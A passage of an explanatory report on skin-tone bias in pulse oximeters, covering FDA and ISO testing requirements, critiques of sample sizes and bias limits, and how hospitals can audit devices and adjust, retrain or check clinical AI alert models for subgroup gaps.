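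Staff classify the volunteers by comparing each person's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colors. At least a quarter of the volunteers should fall in each of three groups (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, the darkest). Staff also calculate the individual typology angle from instrument readings at the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. At least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower at the forehead.

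Manufacturers have to meet the limit on bias both between the Monk groups and across a 100° range of the measured angle. The FDA also wants them to account for every volunteer and every reading, including invalid ones. That would expose an oximeter that often fails to get a signal from dark skin.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, the EXAKT study, accepts that the draft partly solves the problem but questions the 1.5-point limit. In the earlier example of patients with an SaO2 of 90%, where staff act on a reading of 94% or less, an unbiased oximeter missed 5.5% of cases. With a bias of 1.5 points, it would miss 15.9%, nearly three times as many.

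Requiring 95% confidence makes the limit stricter than it looks. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each group has 50 people, the confidence interval extends about 0.6 points each way, so a device would pass only if the measured difference were 0.9 points or less. But a true difference of 0.9 points would still raise the missed cases to about 11%, double the rate without bias. Limiting the false negative rate at the readings where staff act would address the danger more directly.

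### The critique by Lipnick and colleagues

Lipnick and colleagues, in the critique reprinted by Medical Brief, call the FDA's draft a significant improvement but doubt that every study needs 150 people. The right number depends on how much the oximeter's errors vary. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could run such large studies soon, because of the cost and the shortage of laboratories. The market might shrink and prices might rise, which would harm patients if fewer of them could get an oximeter. They prefer an adaptive study, which starts smaller and adds volunteers if the early results are unclear. The FDA allows this in the draft but doesn't give a minimum size.

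They also object that manufacturers could still warm volunteers' hands, which may hide a skin-tone error. The FDA would only ask manufacturers to report the range of signal strength. It would also let them keep running their own tests and would not require any testing on patients.

Another gap is that a study could satisfy the skin-tone rules even if an instrument classed only 12.5% of its volunteers, about 19 of 150, as having dark skin. Staff would classify everyone else's skin tone by eye. Lipnick and colleagues add that the limits on bias rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

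### The 2026 international standard

The International Organization for Standardization moved faster than the FDA. In April 2026 it replaced the 2017 edition of its oximeter standard with *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). The new edition lowers the maximum A_RMS and requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones. It also requires manufacturers to determine how bias differs with pigmentation and to disclose more about their results.

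A 2025 draft of the standard set the minimum at 24 volunteers, including six from the three darkest Monk categories and six from the lightest, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The final numbers may differ. With six people in each group and the same 1.5-point spread, the confidence interval would extend 1.7 points each way, so even an oximeter with no measured difference between the groups could not meet the FDA's proposed limit with 95% confidence.

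*Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that companies and others have pressed the FDA to follow the ISO standard more closely and to justify its larger sample. A smaller study is cheaper, but it can't show that a difference is small unless people's errors vary much less than assumed here.

### New oximeters with skin-tone claims

In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance of an oximeter system with a new processor, which it says gives more consistent readings across skin tones. The company tested the technology in three studies on a total of 71 volunteers, 20 of whom had dark skin. Medtronic (2026) reports an A_RMS between 1.33 and 1.69 points but does not report the difference in bias between skin tones. If the scatter was 1.5 points and the other volunteers' readings had no bias, an A_RMS of 1.69 would be consistent with a bias of about 1.5 points in the dark-skinned group.

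Philips gives a more relevant figure for its new clip sensor, which was cleared in July and has an A_RMS of 1.6 points. The company says accuracy differs by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this comparison covers saturations from 85% to 100%. It therefore leaves out the low range where volunteer studies found the largest errors.

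Both companies' results come from volunteers. A hospital should ask for the bias, scatter and number of people in each skin-tone group, then check the device on its own patients. Scatter deserves as much attention as bias. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* reported that two of three oximeters failed to meet the 2013 FDA guidance. The researchers did not demonstrate a skin-tone bias but could not exclude a small one, and they considered random error the main problem.

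### Oximeters already in hospitals

Clearing new oximeters doesn't remove older ones from use. The draft guidance recommends that manufacturers test the devices they already sell and send the FDA the results. If only the label changes, the FDA generally intends to finish its review within 30 days. The agency expects some current oximeters to pass without significant changes and plans to publish a list of those that pass.

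Manufacturers don't have to take part, and Lipnick and colleagues worry that companies will test new models first and leave hospitals to pay for upgrades. Meanwhile, a hospital can audit its oximeters by model and replace the worst models first, starting where staff rarely draw arterial blood. It can also tell staff not to withhold care solely because a reading is just above a cut-off.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would be cheaper, but it would work poorly. Hospitals rarely record skin pigment, and race is a misleading substitute, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out. A Black patient with light skin might get a reading that is too low and be given oxygen they don't need. The right correction would also differ between oximeter models.

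Subtracting a fixed amount also would not reduce the scatter in readings. In the model by Benner and colleagues, a Black patient with a reading of 94% has a 14% chance of an SaO2 below 88%. Subtracting the 0.72-point difference in average bias would lower that only to about 11%, still above the 7% for White patients. A correction inside the device, based on the patient's own skin or light signal, avoids using race but still needs testing against SaO2.

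### Options for an AI model

A hospital that finds a gap in an AI model has more choices, because it can often change how staff use the model without waiting for the manufacturer.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The team knows who is affected but not why | Staff forget the warning or can't act on it |
| Restrict use | Staff can easily identify the affected patients | Those patients lose any benefit from the model |
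| Change the threshold | Scores run too low in one group | More false alarms |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients poorly in one group | The new version creates another gap |
| Withdraw | Patients do better without the model | Staff no longer have a good substitute |

A useful warning specifies what the user should do. A radiologist can act on "do not rely on a clear result if the patient has a pacemaker", but not on "may be less accurate in some patients".

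Before withdrawing a model, the hospital should compare it with the care that would replace it. Suppose the model misses 31 of 100 cases in one group and 50 of 100 in another, but staff working without it would miss 45 and 60, respectively. Withdrawing the model would narrow the gap between the groups from 19 cases to 15 but add 24 missed cases overall. Restricting or correcting the model would probably be better.

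### Changing an alert threshold

The deterioration alert described earlier scores each patient in group B 5 points lower than an equally sick patient in group A. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom get worse.

| Alert threshold | Missed, group A | False alarms, group A | Missed, group B | False alarms, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 for everyone | 31 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 for everyone | 16 | 143 | 31 | 60 |
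| 55 for group A, 50 for group B | 31 | 60 | 31 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold for group B catches 19 more patients and causes 40 more false alarms. Lowering it for everyone catches more patients in both groups, but it adds 123 false alarms and leaves a gap of 15 missed cases between the groups. Staff who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

The separate threshold works well here because group B's scores differ from group A's only by a constant shift. Suppose instead that stable patients average 40 in both groups, while patients who get worse average 60 in group A and 55 in group B. Cutting group B's missed cases from 50 to 31 would then raise its false alarms from 60 to 143. No threshold for group B could match both of group A's error rates, so the model would need better data or retraining.

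In the shifted example, the same score doesn't mean the same illness, so a single threshold treats equally sick patients differently. This answers the common objection that separate thresholds would treat two patients with the same score differently because of their race or sex, but only if the shift is real. If one group only appears to have more missed cases because staff prevent more events there, a separate threshold would add false alarms without correcting anything.

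Group-specific thresholds depend on accurate records. If records put 29% of group B in the wrong group, the alert would still use a threshold of 55 for those patients and would miss about 36 cases instead of 31. Basing the threshold on the cause of the error avoids much of this problem. For instance, if scores run low on one brand of scanner, the hospital can set a separate threshold for that brand, which the image file usually identifies. Before basing thresholds on race or sex, a hospital should check whether discrimination law allows it.

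### Retraining under a change control plan

Retraining a model can correct errors that changing its threshold cannot, provided the new data have accurate labels. More SpO2 readings, for example, would not help a model learn to detect the low oxygen that oximeters miss.

A 2022 law lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new 510(k) submission for each one. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

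For a chest X-ray model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain on images from new scanners but not to add detection of a new disease. The plan's tests matter most, because if the new version only has to match the old one's overall accuracy, the manufacturer could release an update that helps most patients but misses more cases in a small group. The plan should therefore set a performance limit for each important group, measured at the threshold where staff act, and specify what happens if there are too few data to check this.

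### Checking a fix for new gaps

The team should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, excluding any used in the retraining. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters has a similar rule, under which volunteers who helped calibrate a device should not take part in its accuracy study.

Suppose the smaller group has 300 stored cases. The old version catches 210 of them and the new one catches 234, an improvement of 8 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 15 points if each version were tested on a separate set of 300.

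The comparison also identifies the patients whose results changed. The new version might catch 36 cases that the old one missed, but miss 12 that the old one caught. Clinicians should review those 12. If nine of them have pacemakers, the retraining has probably created a new problem for patients with pacemakers while solving the old one.

The team then repeats the comparison for every group on its list, checking false alarms as well, and runs the new version on current patients without showing its output to staff. If the results hold up, a few hospitals can start using it before the rest. The statistical checks described earlier continue after release, because stored cases can't show how staff will respond.

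### Fast fixes and fast mistakes

More than five years passed between the oximeter audit and the new clearances of 2026, and hospitals will need more time to replace their devices. A software company can send an update to every customer in days, whether the update fixes a problem or introduces one.

The ten hospitals together scan 200,000 patients a year, including about 27 a day who have the disease. If an update lowered sensitivity from 80% to 70% in everyone, the hospitals would miss about 19 more cases in a week. If sensitivity fell by that much only in the smaller group, a control chart using pooled data would take about 26 days on average to detect the drop, even if every diagnosis arrived immediately. A single hospital would need more than eight months. Each hospital should therefore keep the previous version ready to restore.

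Hospitals may also receive a correction at different times. More than 100 health care organizations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the second. A warning about a gap in performance between subgroups has to list the affected versions, and someone has to know which hospitals run them.

A local correction can cause errors if the manufacturer later corrects the same bias. Suppose a hospital lowers the alert threshold for group B to 50, and the manufacturer then releases a version that removes the 5-point shift. If the hospital keeps its lower threshold, false alarms in group B will rise from 60 to 143. The hospital should review every local adjustment when it installs an update.

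The same applies when a hospital replaces its oximeters. A deterioration alert that uses SpO2 may have learned from devices that read too high in dark skin. More accurate oximeters will give those patients lower readings and probably higher scores, so staff will get more alerts even though the model hasn't changed. If the hospital replaces the devices one ward at a time, equally sick patients could get different scores on different wards. The hospital should check the alert's error rates by group and by oximeter model, before and after the change.
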